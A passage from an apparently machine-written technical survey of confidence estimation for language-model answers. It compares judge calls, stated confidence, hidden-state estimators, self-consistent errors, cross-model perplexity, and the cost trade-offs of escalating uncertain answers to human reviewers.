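Del and colleagues also had the model read its finished reasoning in a separate call and rate its confidence. In a comparison on some of the same tasks, the best version of this judge had an AUROC of 0.738 in mathematics, against 0.732 for asking for a confidence rating along with the answer. They conclude that the extra call is better used to generate a second answer. They did not use token entropy, so the experiment doesn't show how much either rating would add to it.

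*Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (2026) combines stated confidence with token probabilities to break ties. It uses the probability weighting described earlier, but applies it to each digit separately instead of to the whole score. Suppose a model writes "95" after giving the first digit a 70% chance of being 9 and a 30% chance of being 8, and the second a 60% chance of being 5 and a 40% chance of being 0. The first digit contributes 0.7 × 90 + 0.3 × 80 = 87 and the second contributes 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 0 = 3, so the score is 90.

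### Stated confidence with hidden features

*When Words Fall Short* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares stated confidence with a trained estimator, a second copy of the model that reads the question and answer and computes a score from its last hidden state. For Qwen3-8B on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, the estimator had an AUROC of 0.757. Stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.596, even after training that rewarded the model for stating it accurately, and P(True) had 0.543.

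Combining the signals by also giving the estimator the model's written self-assessment didn't help. The AUROC was 0.753 on HotpotQA, and on mathematics it fell from 0.862 to 0.828. The two versions of the answering model were trained differently, so the self-assessment may not be the only cause.

Xu and colleagues had more success training the two models alternately. They first rewarded the answering model for correct answers and for reasoning that helped the estimator predict correctness accurately. Then they retrained the estimator on the new answers. The AUROC rose to 0.800 on HotpotQA and 0.878 on mathematics. On 1,000 questions, this system was 10% faster than one that writes out its confidence, because the estimator doesn't generate text, but it needs memory for a second model. The answering model no longer states its confidence, so the system combines hidden features with written reasoning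 instead.

### Errors that a model repeats every time

Many of these methods assume that a model is uncertain or gives varying answers when it is wrong. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied an exception, self-consistent errors, in which 15 sampled answers all have the same meaning as the original wrong one. Among Qwen models with 3 to 72 billion parameters and Llama models with 1 to 70 billion, the larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors but about as many self-consistent errors, or slightly more.

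The team then tested how well each signal separates correct answers from each kind of error. The table gives the range of AUROCs across four models and two question sets.

| Signal | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Token probability | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| P(True) | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |

Semantic entropy often did worse than guessing on self-consistent errors, because these errors have almost no semantic entropy, while some correct answers vary across samples. P(True) was also less accurate on these errors, which fits the finding that models tend to judge their own wrong answers correct. But it still beat token probability on self-consistent errors in six of the eight tests, with an AUROC of about 0.75 in two of them. A self-judge can therefore catch some errors that entropy misses, though both miss many others.

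### A second model's reading

Different models often make different errors. Llama-3.1-70B consistently repeated only 9.6% of Qwen2.5-14B's self-consistent errors. Tan and colleagues therefore had a second model read each answer, trained a probe on the second model's hidden states, and averaged its score with that of a probe on the original model. When they trained and tested the probes on the same question set, this raised the AUROC for self-consistent errors by 0.01 to 0.08. Even a 3-billion-parameter second model helped detect errors in a 7-billion-parameter model's answers.

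A second model can also help predict errors without any labels. In *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, Gorbett and Jana (2026) gave a second model the question and the first model's answer, and computed the answer's perplexity from the second model's token probabilities. In their example, the first model writes that the United States entered the Second World War in 1942. The second model gives "1942" a low probability, which flags the answer as a likely error. The second model writes nothing, so the check takes a single pass through the text.

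On the multiple-choice questions of MMLU, the second model's perplexity on the first model's answers had an average AUROC of 0.73 across 15 pairs of models, compared with 0.59 for the first model's own token entropy. The second model didn't have to be much stronger. Qwen-7B's perplexity on the answers of OLMo-7B, a model of the same size from another family, had an AUROC of 0.90, compared with 0.50 for OLMo's own entropy.

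The advantage depends on the task. On trivia questions without a supporting text, the first model's entropy was slightly better (0.78 against 0.75). With a supporting text, Qwen-7B's perplexity on Mistral-7B's answers scored 0.42, while Mistral's own entropy scored 0.85. Gorbett and Jana attribute such failures to knowledge gaps that both models share. The second model may also give a correct answer a low probability because it would have worded the answer differently.

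When the second model was asked directly whether the answer was right, its P(True) predicted correctness at close to chance on MMLU (0.52) and modestly on GSM8K (0.60). Having the second model solve the problem and comparing the final answers worked much better on GSM8K (0.90), but requires a full second solution. None of these tests combined the second model's signal with the first model's entropy.

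Different models can also share a bias. Rao and Callison-Burch examined 12 essay scores where Jev disagreed with the human raters despite a confidence of at least 0.89. Three language models gave the same wrong score in 33 of 36 verdicts. About 18 would have matched if the models' errors were independent. Agreement between judges is weak evidence when all of them score too harshly.

### When to call the judge

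The extra call for a judge score is worthwhile only if the score can change the decision. Suppose a review costs $1, an undetected error costs $8, and reviewers find every error. An answer is then worth reviewing if its probability of error is above 0.125. The following example uses invented figures for a day with 10,000 answers.

| Token entropy | Answers | Wrong answers | Cost without a judge | Cost with a judge, before calls | Saving per call |
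|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| low | 6,000 | 120 | $960 | $630 | $0.06 |
| middle | 3,000 | 450 | $3,000 | $1,752 | $0.42 |
| high | 1,000 | 600 | $1,000 | $1,000 | $0 |

In the middle group, 15% of the answers are wrong, so staff would review all 3,000 if there were no judge. The judge rejects 600, including 306 of the wrong ones. Staff review only those 600, and the 144 wrong answers that the judge accepts cost $1,152. In the high group, even the answers the judge accepts are wrong often enough to need a review, so staff review every answer regardless of the verdict.

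Without a judge, staff would accept the whole low group, and its 120 errors would cost $960. The judge rejects 150 of these answers, of which 60 are wrong. Reviewing the rejected answers costs $150, and the other 60 errors cost $480.

An expensive judge, such as one that writes a long check for 20 cents, is worth calling only in the middle group, where entropy is inconclusive. If reading P(True) costs a tenth of a cent, it is worth doing in the low group too, because it may catch confident errors that entropy can't detect.

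A developer can also start with a judge that needs little compute and follow it with one that needs more. The staged check by Villuri and colleagues, described earlier, does this with a single model and needs no labelled data to set a threshold. But it finds cases where the verdict probability is unreliable, which can differ from those where the judge is unsure.

### Passing answers to people

Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Performance Predictors*, studied escalation in content moderation, where a model decides whether a text or video breaks a rule. The model gave its decision and its confidence in one reply, and could also mark the evidence as insufficient or the rule as unclear. A linear model combined these signals with the token probabilities of the decision to predict whether the decision was right.

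On OpenAI's set of 1,680 moderation texts, combining the signals raised the AUROC for GPT-4o-mini to 0.93, from 0.84 for the best single token-probability score. It made almost no difference for GPT-4o (0.90 against 0.91). The results were mixed on 1,500 videos in 12 languages, and the AUROC for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite fell from 0.75 to 0.68.

In the study, removing only stated confidence raised costs by roughly 5% to 15%, and removing only token probabilities raised them more for most models. This is direct evidence that stated confidence can add useful information to token probabilities, although the costs were calculated with a flawed formula.

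For GPT-4o-mini, the paper reports a cost of $127 with no reviews, $132 with the best token-probability threshold and $38 with the combination. The $38 can't be the full cost, because the combination's reviews alone would cost $89. The 135 errors in the test cost $127 without reviews, or $0.94 each. A review costs 0.64 times as much, or $0.60, and the combination sent 148 decisions to reviewers. The formula counts the benefit of each caught error twice, because it leaves the error's cost out of the total and then subtracts that cost as well.

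The formula implies that reviewers caught about 95 errors and missed about 40. With the combined signals, reviews and missed errors together cost about $127, compared with about $229 for the token-probability threshold. Having no reviews would also have cost about $127, so the reviews only broke even. At these prices, a review saves money only when the decision is more than 64% likely to be wrong, and about 64% of the reviewed decisions were wrong.

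Simple rules for choosing which answers to check, such as word count, are also worth testing. In *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026), a system answered 75.8% of questions correctly without checks. Checking a share of the answers, chosen by token entropy, raised accuracy to between 81.7% and 90.2%, depending on how many the system could check. Choosing them by word count gave 79.2% to 87.6%, so entropy was only about 3 points better. Stated confidence can be worse than either. In the dice experiment in *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels*, escalating the cases with the lowest stated confidence worked no better than choosing cases at random.

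### When to refit

The weights describe how one model's scores relate to its errors on one kind of question. Chauhan and colleagues tested whether the weights transfer between datasets on the same subject, for example by training on one mathematics dataset and testing on the other. The transferred combination beat the best single signal in 23 of 28 cases, tied in two and lost in three. Its AUROC was at most 0.03 below that of a combination trained on questions from the test dataset.

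They did not test whether a combination transfers to another subject or model. Their results for single signals suggest that reusing a combination on a different model is risky. On OpenR1-Math, a combination fitted to Gemini 2.5 Flash would rely heavily on P(True), which was one of the weaker signals for GPT-4o. The combination therefore needs to be refitted on new labels whenever the model that writes the answers is updated. The same applies when the judge prompt changes, because that can shift P(True) even if the answers stay the same.

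If only the share of wrong answers changes, for instance because users start to ask harder questions, the developer can keep the weights and adjust the constant. The adjustment is the logarithm of the new odds of an error minus the logarithm of the old odds. If the error rate rises from 10% to 20%, the constant goes up by ln(0.25) − ln(0.111), or 0.81. In the first example, this would raise answer A's error probability from 0.06 to 0.13, above the review threshold of 0.10.

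The labels for these checks can't come only from the answers that staff review, because the system had already flagged those as possible errors. Staff also need to label a random sample of the accepted answers. Otherwise, a new kind of confident error could become common without appearing in the data.
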